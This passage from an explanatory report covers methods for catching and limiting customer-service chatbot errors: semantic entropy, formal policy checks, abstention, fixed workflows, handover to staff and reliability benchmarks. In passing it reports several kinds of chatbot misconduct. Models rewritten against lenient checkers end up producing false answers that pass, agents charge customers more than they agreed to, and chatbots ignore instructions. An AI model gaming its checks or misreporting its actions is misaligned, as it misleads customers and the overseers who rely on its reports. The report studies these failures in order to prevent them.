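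The software asks the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It then groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in one group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about France's capital. A language model or a smaller classifier makes that judgment. If p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

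SE = −Σ p × log₂ p

summed over the groups. A high value means the answers disagree.

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot is asked ten times who pays the return postage. If four answers promise a prepaid label, three tell the customer to pay and three offer a free collection, the entropy is about 1.57. If all ten promise a label, it is zero. The company chooses a cut-off and withholds the answer when the entropy exceeds it.

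Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that treats every wording as a different answer. Semantic entropy can still raise a false alarm when the software groups answers incorrectly. In one case, it separated answers that gave the full date on which a television service launched from answers that gave only the year.

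Later results are mixed. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.657 and 0.778 with three small models. *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.595 on its own test, compared with 0.825 for its detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error the model repeats every time. For about 12% of one Llama model's hallucinations, Li and colleagues got ten identical answers. They then trained models to vary their wording more, which also made wrong answers disagree more often. This raised the AUROC in most of their tests, in one case from 0.732 to 0.839. A company can use this method only with a model it can train.

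Longer replies take more work to check by comparing versions, because two versions may mention different facts without contradicting each other. To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. With this method, a support reply with five claims and two questions per claim would need 30 extra answers.

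### Turning a policy into logic

Amazon's automated reasoning checks compare a reply with formal rules rather than with text. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes how the system works. The paper is by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells the system.

The company first uploads its policy. A language model processes the document in sections, defines variables such as "days since purchase" and "bought in the sale", and writes rules that connect them. For the shoe shop, one rule would be that no refund is due on shoes bought in the sale. The software merges the results, and staff can review the rules and test them on sample questions.

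When the chatbot drafts an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables. Each translation has premises, such as "bought in the sale" and "21 days since purchase", and a conclusion, such as "refund due". A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true at once, compares the translations. By default, all three must agree. The solver then tests the conclusion against the rules and returns a verdict.

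| Verdict | Meaning | In the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the answer | "We can't refund sale boots" |
| Invalid | The rules prove the opposite | "We'll refund your sale boots" |
| Satisfiable | The answer may be true or false | A refund promised before the customer has mentioned the sale |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | A customer says the shop has already refunded her sale boots |
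| Ambiguous translation | The translations disagree | "I got them in the January offer" |
| No translation | The policy has no variables for it | Who pays the postage |

A logic solver can catch errors that a language model judge misses. In An and colleagues' example, a park charges a low-season fee with a senior discount, plus a processing charge and a tax, and lets visitors buy credits. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough to get in. Two Claude models acting as judges accepted this answer, but the solver found that the visitor could get in for about $35.34 by buying $15 of credits for $9.

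The system's weak point is translating policies into rules. An and colleagues also tried it on Ryanair's refund policy, which begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later makes exceptions, including one for passengers denied boarding. The software turned the opening sentence into an absolute rule, so it rejected a correct answer about denied boarding as "Impossible".

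AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the check also misses statements the policy's variables can't express, so a Valid verdict doesn't cover them. If a reply correctly offers an exchange and adds that the box contains a prepaid label, the system may validate the exchange without checking the claim about the label.

AWS launched the product in August 2025 with a claim of "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It was still advertising up to 99% accuracy in June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest figure in An and colleagues' paper is 99.4%, for a measure they call soundness:

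soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

The system approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, but a system that approved nothing would score 100% on avoiding wrong approvals. This system approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and 42.4% of all its verdicts were right.

An and colleagues ran other checkers on the same questions, which were about policies with many conditions. They created most of the wrong answers by removing or reversing conditions, so the errors may not be typical of real chatbots.

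| Checker | Wrong answers stopped | Correct answers not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reasoning, three translations | 98.2% | 85.1% |
| Automated reasoning, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 93.7% | 64.6% |
| The same judge with extended reasoning | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 13.7% |
| MiniCheck, a claim-checking model | 65.1% | 15.6% |

At these rates, automated reasoning would approve about 1,450 of the 9,700 good answers in the earlier example and 5 of the 300 wrong ones. Only 0.4% of approved answers would be wrong, but the chatbot would answer fewer than 15% of questions without further help.

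For the Ryanair policy, several hours of human revision raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. The test included only 18 wrong answers, though, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be above 10%.

### Rewriting until the check approves

A company can send a flagged answer back to the model with the checker's objections and ask for a new version, rather than discard the answer. An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses and found that three rounds of revision raised the share of answers judged Valid from 9% to 46%. Many of the original answers had left out a condition, which the solver's feedback identified.

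Rewriting is risky with a lenient checker, because the model may eventually produce a false answer that passes. An and colleagues included 14 questions that couldn't be answered from their documents. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, three of the model-based checkers had approved answers to all 14, while automated reasoning had approved an answer to one.

Rewriting also can't fix errors that the checker misses. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 81% of flagged answers contained hallucinations, but the detector missed another 203 hallucinated answers. The study used several automatic judges to measure what remained after the repairs, and they often gave conflicting results.

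### Errors that pass every check

The shoe shop's answer of 30 days is out of date, but it passes a grounding check because it matches the shop's page. A judge given the same page will also approve it, ten sampled answers will all agree on it, and a formal rule derived from the page will prove it. These methods can confirm that an answer follows from what the company wrote, so they can't catch errors in the company's own text.

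A checker can also share the chatbot's mistakes. For example, both might misread "exchange within 30 days" as permission for a refund. If a chatbot gets 3% of answers wrong and the checker independently misses a fifth of those errors, 0.6% of all answers are errors that reach the customer. But if the checker shares the misreading behind half of the errors, it misses all of that half plus a fifth of the rest, and the figure rises to 1.8%.

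Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such overlap is common between related judges. A judge given worked examples had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.93 against labels written by a language model, but 0.69 against human labels. The judge had made many of the same mistakes as the labelling model. A company that tests its checker against another model's verdicts may therefore greatly overestimate how well the checker works. Using a judge from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

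### Delay in chat and in speech

All these checks take time. An and colleagues report that automated reasoning takes an average of 5 to 15 seconds to check each answer. Sampling can be faster because a computer can generate ten answers at the same time, but it still has to wait for the longest one to finish and then compare them.

A customer typing to a support chatbot may barely notice a five-second delay while the system checks its answer. In a spoken conversation, that much silence sounds like a fault, and a driver may start repeating the order just as the system replies. If an order takes six replies, a five-second check on each adds half a minute to a visit that averages a little over five minutes, and a 15-second check adds a minute and a half.

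Voice systems can hide some of a model's delay by speaking the start of a reply while the model is still writing the rest. They can't do this when a check needs the complete reply, and AWS's automated reasoning doesn't support such streaming. Checking afterwards is too late, because the customer may already have heard that a sauce contains no peanuts. A drive-through can reserve slow checks for questions about allergens and say "Let me look that up" while they run. For orders, ordinary software can compare the items with the menu almost instantly.

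### Fewer answers, fewer errors

A company can also have the model decline to answer when it is unsure, though ordinary benchmarks discourage this. The model then answers fewer questions, but the error rate among the answers it does give falls only if the withheld answers are wrong more often than the rest.

Suppose a chatbot would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If it declines 300 at random, about 140 of its 700 answers will still be wrong, the same 20% error rate. If it has a good signal of its own uncertainty, the 300 it declines might include 150 of the errors. The error rate then falls to 50 in 700, or about 7%, though the chatbot has also withheld 150 correct answers. With a better signal, it could make fewer errors while answering the same number of questions.

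The easiest approach is to change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that asks the model to give its confidence, states the payoff for each outcome and lists principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure facts, and the models answered without looking anything up.

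| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Ordinary | 97% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ordinary | 99.9% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% |
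| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The plain instruction made Llama decline to answer almost everything, but with Gemini it worked about as well as I-CALM, so a company can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will suit another.

Zong and colleagues asked the models for a best guess after every abstention to see whether they had declined the right questions. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. A simpler method, which ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the top ones, did slightly better for this model. Its error rate was 32.3% when it kept the same number of answers as I-CALM.

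The models didn't follow the payoffs closely. With these payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right, because at 70% answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, the same as abstaining. If GPT-5 mini had judged its chances correctly and followed this rule, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 35.5% were. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 barely changed the error rate, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut it to 28.5%. A company may therefore reduce errors more by presenting "I don't know" as a good answer in its prompt than by writing "wrong answers are extremely costly".

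Training can make the payoffs real. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. A correct answer again earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
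|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 29% |
| −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 36% |
| 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 18% |

Only the highest reward for abstaining lowered the error rate among the answers the model gave, and it also reduced the number of correct answers by more than a quarter. At a reward of zero, the model abstained twice as often as before training, but its answers were no more reliable. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The other model, Granite 2B, abstained on every question at a reward of 0.3. On open-ended mathematics problems, the same kind of training didn't teach Granite to abstain, because it so rarely said "I don't know" that the reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

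A separate program can decide which of a model's answers to release. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3 14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, then trained a second copy of the model to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right. They used another 500 questions to convert the second copy's scores into probabilities that an answer was right. In one test they released only answers with a probability above 65%, and in another only those above 85%.

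On new questions from the same trivia collection, this selector raised coverage to 30.9%, averaged over the two thresholds, from 20.2% with a filter based on the original model's own confidence. The error rate among the released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The researchers also tried training the answering model with rewards, but the results varied too much between runs to show a benefit.

The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a collection of questions people had typed into Google. It released answers to only 9.5% of them, and automatic grading marked 43.0% of those answers wrong, though some were correct answers in unexpected wording. Even with the threshold at 85%, which should have kept errors below 15%, about a third of the released answers were marked wrong. A company that buys or builds a selector therefore needs to set the threshold on a sample of its own customers' questions,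 with people marking the answers, and check it again when customers start asking about something new.

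## Limiting what the chatbot can do and handing over to staff

A company can prevent some errors without checking whether what the chatbot says is true. It can have ordinary software, instead of the language model, supply the refund wording, check the customer's identity or reject an impossible order. These limits work the same way every time, but they stop the chatbot from doing some things that a sensible employee would do.

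### Approved wording

Staff can write and approve answers to policy questions in advance. When a customer asks about returns, the language model only identifies the subject, and software sends the approved text unchanged. The shoe shop's chatbot then can't change 30 days to 60 or add that the customer needs the original box.

The model can still pick the wrong answer, such as the ordinary refund rule for someone who bought sale boots. Staff can also approve an incorrect script, and Air Canada's chatbot may have been repeating one.

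The customer also gets a policy instead of an answer to her question. She may have to read a paragraph about sale shoes, worn shoes, gifts and faulty shoes, and work out which part applies to her. Staff could write a separate answer for every case, but four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations. As a compromise, software can fill in a template to produce "You can exchange these boots until 14 June", calculating the date from the order record, but only after the customer has given an order number.

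### Fixed steps for refunds and identity checks

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, makes Agentforce, a tool for building AI customer service agents. In earlier versions, the language model determined every step, so it could handle the same request differently on different days. In the current version, generally available since February 2026, a company can write some steps as code and leave others to the model.

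Salesforce uses a bank transfer to explain the design. The code collects the two account numbers and the amount, compares the amount with a limit, and looks up the balance. A variable starts as "false" and becomes "true" only when every check succeeds. Until then, the transfer isn't on the list of actions the model receives, so the model can't make one, whatever the customer says. When the transfer is available, the account numbers and amount come from stored values, not from the model's interpretation of the conversation.

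The shoe shop could protect its returns codes in the same way. The software would ask for an order number and a postcode, and give the model access to the action that issues a code only after finding a matching order.

Developers can still undermine the design by letting the model set the variable that unlocks an action, which Salesforce warns them never to do. They also have to lock the action again after it runs, or the model may repeat it and a customer could receive the same refund twice. If an action shows its result directly to the customer, Agentforce skips any code scheduled to run after the model's reply, including any checks the developer put there.

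Even when code controls whether a refund is issued, the chatbot can still announce one that never happened. In Salesforce's example, code calculates how much money the customer is short and assembles the error message, but the model still delivers it. For refunds, a company could have ordinary software send a fixed confirmation once the payment system reports success.

Fixed steps also exclude customers with unusual circumstances. Someone returning a gift may not have an order number. A clerk might accept the giver's name instead, but a fixed procedure can only refuse or hand over to staff. Salesforce itself warns that an agent with too many fixed rules becomes expensive to maintain and handles real conversations poorly. It recommends leaving open-ended support and low-stakes questions to the model.

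### Menus, caps and confirmation

A menu check, which keeps another restaurant's food out of an order, works well only if the menu is current. According to Revell, the system Omilia supplies to Taco Bell adapts to each restaurant's menu, current stock and limited-time offers, so it should also avoid selling lemonade that has run out. But a menu check also prevents customers from ordering anything the till has no code for. For example, an employee can cut a burger in half for two children, but the voice system can't record the request.

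A cap on the quantity of each item stops absurd orders and some serious mishearings. If the restaurant sets the cap based on past orders, few orders will need to go to staff. Suppose one order in 1,000 includes more than 12 of the same item. A restaurant that takes 2,000 orders a week and caps each item at 12 would send about two orders a week to staff, and one of those might be a real order for an office party.

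Caps on money need more care, because a customer or a model can split a large amount into smaller ones. A £200 refund limit doesn't stop two £150 refunds unless the software adds them up. In Salesforce's bank example, a customer who exceeds the transfer limit can split the payment into several transfers. That is convenient if the limit is only technical, but if the bank set it to contain mistakes or fraud, it also needs a limit on the daily total.

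A minimum price works the same way. If the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot had been able to complete sales, the sales software could have rejected any price below a manager's minimum, whatever the chatbot had agreed to. But the chatbot would also be unable to match a competitor's offer below that minimum, which a salesperson might do to keep a customer.

Asking customers to confirm the details before they pay catches errors they can recognise, such as a wrong drink or amount. This works only if the software makes sure the payment matches what the customer saw. When the simulated airline customer agreed to pay $69, the software could have stored that amount and rejected the agent's charge of $209.

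Every customer has to confirm the order, even when it is right. If the read-back takes eight seconds, a restaurant with 2,000 orders a week adds almost four and a half hours to the total time cars spend at the speaker. Customers who confirm often may also start saying yes without listening.

### Salesforce's move towards fixed rules

Salesforce is the clearest example of a large supplier combining fixed rules with language models. Winkelmeyer (2025), who leads the company's work with outside developers, described Agent Script, the language in which companies write the fixed steps. In October 2025 it was in a pilot, with a public test version due in November.

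In December, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. The company also had trouble with agents losing track of their task when customers changed the subject.

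Two second-hand accounts give more detail. Longport reports that a model began to leave out instructions when it was given more than eight. According to Cygnus Alpha, Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. A fixed rule easily solves this problem by having software send the survey whenever a conversation ends.

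*Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* (Morgan) reports that Salesforce called the story an oversimplification, but Salesforce's own statements were close to it. The company's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) describes the unpredictability of language models as a liability in core business operations and adds, "Businesses cannot hallucinate a financial transaction." In a later post, Salesforce concedes that guiding an agent by prompts alone often gives inconsistent results. The disagreement is over whether adding fixed rules counts as a retreat.

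Salesforce appears to have kept building on language models since then. In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership that connects Anthropic's Claude to its customers' data, workflows and business rules, starting with a tool for sales staff. In September it introduced seven ready-made agents, six of them on general release (Rijo, 2026, *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*). *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption* (Tredger, 2026) lists a help agent called Casey and a shopping agent called Carter. Each starts with one specific job, which also limits what can go wrong.

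Amazon's automated reasoning checks also put policy rules outside the model, though they check its answers instead of controlling its actions. It is unclear how much Salesforce's approach reduces errors. The company reported in December 2025 that more than 18,500 organisations had started using its agents. This shows demand, but a buyer would learn more from the same agent's error rate before and after developers added fixed steps.

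### When to call a person

Every limit means the system has to refuse some requests, and many of those should go to an employee. The system also needs to hand over when it is failing at a task it is allowed to do.

A request for a person is the easiest handover trigger to recognise, as long as the system understands "agent", "someone real" and the many other ways people ask. But some customers will ask at once, including those the chatbot could have helped.

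Repeated corrections are a good trigger for handing over to staff because the system can count them without determining who is right. Alex Susskind, who kept telling an AI assistant that he wanted one pizza, not two, could have reached an employee after the second attempt. Suppose 100 customers each correct an order, and the system fixes 70 orders on the first attempt, 15 on the second and 3 on the third. Handing over after two failures sends 15 customers to staff. Waiting for a third failure avoids only three of those handovers and makes the other 12 customers repeat themselves again for nothing.

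Low confidence can trigger a handover to staff before the customer notices a problem. This method depends on the signals discussed in the previous section, and it misses errors the system makes with high confidence.

Some handovers come too late. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her shoes and then hands her over to an employee for a question about postage, the employee may never learn about the 60 days. The shop can avoid this by sending questions on certain subjects to staff before the chatbot tries to answer. At a drive-through, an employee who takes over near the end of a muddled order may have to start again, and the driver then spends longer at the speaker than without the AI.

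### What the employee needs, and whether anyone is free

United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*, which applies lessons from Taco Bell to website chatbots, recommends that customers not have to repeat themselves after a handover. To prevent this, the support employee needs the conversation, the customer's record and the reason for the handover. It also helps to know which identity checks the customer has passed and what the chatbot has promised. Salesforce's bank example stores a plain-language reason whenever a check fails, and a company could show that reason to staff as well as to the customer.

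A language model can summarise a long conversation so the employee doesn't have to read it all. But the summary can also contain hallucinations. If it wrongly includes a refund, the employee may repeat the chatbot's mistake with more authority. Software should copy the record of refunds and other actions from the system's log and use the model only to summarise what the customer wants.

None of this helps if no employee is available. The United Nations University article describes customers getting stuck when the system can't help and there is no human in sight. Waiting times also rise steeply as staff get busier. For one employee, with requests arriving at random and varying widely in length, the standard formula is

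average wait = r / (1 − r) × average length of a conversation

where r is the share of time the employee is busy. If conversations last six minutes on average, five handovers an hour keep the employee busy half the time, and customers wait six minutes. With eight an hour, the wait is 24 minutes. With nine, it is 54 minutes.

Larger teams have shorter waits at the same level of busyness, but the pattern is similar. A company that cuts its staff to match the average number of handovers will therefore keep some customers waiting a long time. Handovers also come in bursts. For example, a fault in the payment system may cause the chatbot to hand over hundreds of conversations at once. The company can offer to call customers back, provided the chatbot can actually book the call.

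### Presto's remote order takers

The person who steps in may be thousands of miles from the restaurant. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined one such arrangement at Presto Automation, a Californian supplier of drive-through voice AI. In its order of 14 January 2025, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, the SEC found that the company had misled investors about how much of the work people did. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

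At first, Presto sold a system that ran entirely on technology from another supplier, Hi Auto, without making this clear to investors. It began installing its own technology in September 2022. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed in five filings that its product eliminated human order taking.

In the original version of Presto's own technology, people entered every order. Software turned the driver's speech into text and displayed it to workers elsewhere, including in the Philippines and India. A worker typed the order into the restaurant's system, and software read the confirmation to the driver, who heard a synthetic voice throughout. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but workers still had to enter about 70% of them.

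Presto also told investors that its system completed more than 95% of orders without intervention, but that figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023, one executive warned colleagues that the company was advertising high accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". After the SEC began investigating, Presto explained what the rate measured and disclosed that it averaged 85% across restaurants using its own technology. Remote workers were entering every order at most of those restaurants.

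The restaurants may still have found the service useful, since it freed their employees to do other things. In January 2022, a Presto executive wrote that accuracy wasn't a major concern with people involved and could reach 95% or more. But a buyer who believed the orders were automated would have misjudged both the technology and the cost of expanding it. The SEC also found that Presto's executives knew Hi Auto's system had some support from human agents at the time, so the use of human help wasn't limited to one supplier. A restaurant comparing products should ask how many orders a person helped with, on site or elsewhere.

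The SEC ordered Presto to stop such violations and, after considering its poor finances, did not fine it. A week earlier, Presto (2025) had announced the sale of its business to a group of investors, who kept the name. By then the company had developed a version called Pure AI, which Presto says passes difficult orders directly to restaurant staff.

Presto's technology is now spreading to Dairy Queen restaurants. Fox News' *Dairy Queen's new drive-thrus without humans spark backlash by frustrated customers* reports a Presto spokesperson's claim that the system can accurately process about 90% of orders. It also quotes a Reddit user's complaint that employees have to take over nine times out of ten. The complaint is probably an exaggeration, and the company's figure means little unless we know whether it includes orders that a person corrected.

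### Does watching the AI save work?

If a restaurant relies on its own employees to step in, someone has to notice when they are needed. Briefly's *Taco Bell Reconsiders Voice AI Strategy at the Drive-Through* quotes the chain's digital chief, Dane Mathews, as saying in 2025 that it would recommend that some restaurants, at certain times, "really monitor voice AI and jump in as necessary". Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) reports that the chain wanted staff to work alongside the system during busy hours.

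Employees have the least time to listen during those hours. DDO Foods, a Taco Bell franchisee, hoped instead that voice AI would relieve its staff on busy and late-night shifts.

By October 2026 the company was more positive. Erika Burkhardt, chief legal officer of Taco Bell's owner, said AI ordering helps the chain keep its staff but gave no figures, according to *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate* (Rogelberg, 2026). Omilia, the supplier, more cautiously reported early signs of lower turnover, according to PYMNTS.

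Taco Bell should be able to measure the AI's effect on how many employees quit. PYMNTS cites an official quit rate of 3.5% a month for accommodation and food services in August, the highest of any American industry. At that rate, a restaurant with 30 employees loses about one a month, so a single manager couldn't detect a 10% improvement. Across 890 such restaurants, about 930 people would quit each month, and a 10% fall would mean about 93 fewer departures, far more than chance would normally produce. Comparing these restaurants with similar ones that don't have the AI would make the claim much more convincing.

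Even a proven fall in turnover wouldn't show that the AI saves staff hours. Employees may prefer half-listening to an AI over taking every order themselves, though they have to wear a headset either way.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. In a 1940s experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Restaurant work is more varied, but an employee who is packing bags and has heard the AI take 30 orders correctly may well miss a mistake in the next one. Monitoring is therefore hardest to sustain when the AI rarely makes mistakes.

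### Staff time at two intervention rates

According to QSR Web, Bojangles' system takes more than a million orders a week at nearly 500 restaurants, or about 2,000 per restaurant. If an employee needs one minute to take an order without AI, that comes to 2,000 minutes, or 33.3 hours, a week per restaurant.

With AI, the staff time per order is

m + i × h

where m is the time spent monitoring an average order, i is the intervention rate, and h is the length of an intervention. Suppose an intervention takes a minute and a half, because the employee has to find out what went wrong before fixing it. The mystery shoppers' intervention rates were 3% at Bojangles and 30% at Taco Bell, as The Next Web reports. At 3%, a restaurant with 2,000 orders has 60 interventions a week. At 30%, it has 600.

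| How staff monitor the AI | Weekly staff time at 3% | Weekly staff time at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| They wait for the system to call them | 1.5 hours | 15 hours |
| They listen to every order with half their attention | 18.2 hours | 31.7 hours |
| They listen to every order with full attention | 34.8 hours | 48.3 hours |
| No AI | 33.3 hours | 33.3 hours |

Without monitoring, the AI saves 31.8 hours of staff time a week at a 3% intervention rate and 18.3 hours at 30%. If employees give every order half their attention, the saving at 30% shrinks to less than two hours. If they listen closely to every order, the AI takes more staff time than it saves, even at 3%.

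Intervention counts leave out mistakes that nobody catches, so a low count isn't enough reason to choose a system and stop listening to its orders. On the January 2025 visits, order accuracy was 15 percentage points lower at Bojangles than at Taco Bell, a difference only about as large as its margin of error. If the difference were real, a restaurant with 2,000 orders a week would get 300 more orders wrong. Remaking all of them at three minutes each would take 15 hours, more than the 13.5 hours saved through fewer interventions. In practice, many customers would find the mistake at home and not ask for a replacement, so the restaurant would keep most of the time saved while those customers were left with the wrong order.

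## Why reliable guardrails came after deployment

The German clinic filtered the word "specialist" only after a consumer association complained, and New York City left its chatbot online for almost two years after journalists showed that it encouraged people to break the law. Such delays are partly technical, because a chatbot may pass a test and then fail when a customer makes the same request, and rules that companies wrote for people are hard to check with software. Companies have also measured the wrong things, paid for automation more readily than for accuracy, and failed to foresee what customers would try. They may also not have used safeguards that were already available.

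### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A new chatbot may handle a manager's test refund request correctly but respond differently when a customer makes the same request, because the model generates its words partly at random and customers phrase things differently.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure this. The researchers worked at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. Their test has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays a customer with a written brief, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent receives the company's policy and software for looking up and changing orders. It passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages include the information the customer asked for.

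Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. For example, nine successes in ten runs give an estimate of 36/45, or 80%, for two successes in a row.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every independent run has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, so its pass^8 is 43%. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. Most agents fall in between. For example, if an agent always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the other half, its pass^8 is 58%. In general, an agent with average success p has a pass^k between pᵏ and p, and the more its failures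 cluster on particular tasks, the higher its pass^k.

Three tests show how much this matters. The fourth column assumes that every task is equally hard.

| Test | Model | Success on one run | All runs, if tasks were equally hard | All runs, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, 8 runs | GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | 2% | Under 25% |
| E-Bench, 3 runs | Kimi-K3 (2026) | 74% | 40% | 59% |
| Humanity's First Exam, 16 runs | Average of the five best models (2026) | 97% | 60% | 86% |

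The measured figures are far above the simple prediction, so many of the failures recur on the same tasks. A company can find those tasks by testing and send them to staff. The other failures are harder to find. *E-Bench* (2026), which has agents make changes in software products, reports that Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in three runs on 87.6% of tasks. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 29% of the tasks, and a single demonstration of any of these could have shown either result.

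Chatbots can be inconsistent even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

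Changing a detail was often enough to cause a failure. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. A company that tests one version of each customer question could easily miss the version that fails.

These results don't predict how often a support chatbot will fail. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. On groups without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% when they had to be right every time.

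Newer models haven't necessarily solved the problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. But their reliability score also covers whether an agent takes similar steps and costs a similar amount each time, and whether it can predict when it is likely to fail. An agent could therefore get more answers right every time without raising its score much.

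Because chatbots are inconsistent, a demonstration or short trial can miss errors, but companies could have tested more. If a system completes 300 runs of a task without failing, a company can be about 95% confident that the system's failure rate on that task is below 1%. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents per simulated conversation, including the cost of simulating the customer. At that price, 300 runs would have cost about $183.

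### The latest scores, in text and speech

Agents now do much better on the original tasks. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists results from a test that Sierra ran in early 2026 on Qwen3.5-397B, a model with downloadable weights. The model succeeded on 84.4% of shop tasks and 81.5% of airline tasks, compared with 61% and 35% for GPT-4o earlier. Part of the gain may come from corrections to the test, because some of the original tasks had the wrong expected result.

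A later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench (2025), added harder support tasks in which the customer also has to carry out steps. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of acting alone.

Speech makes the same tasks harder. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer service tasks from the text tests. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. Many failures began when the agent misheard a name or one letter of a code and couldn't confirm the caller's identity.

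Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports a best score of 30% for a model from August 2025 and 67% for one from April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists Phonic 1.1 at 82.8%, Gemini 4 Live at 75.0% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 74.5% on the newer τ-Voice 2.0. The August 2025 model scores about 30% on both versions, so the newer test doesn't seem to be much easier.

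These are average success rates, not pass^k, the chance of succeeding at the same task k times in a row. For Phonic 1.1, pass^8 could be anywhere from 22% to 83%, depending on how much its failures cluster on the same tasks.

### Policies written for people

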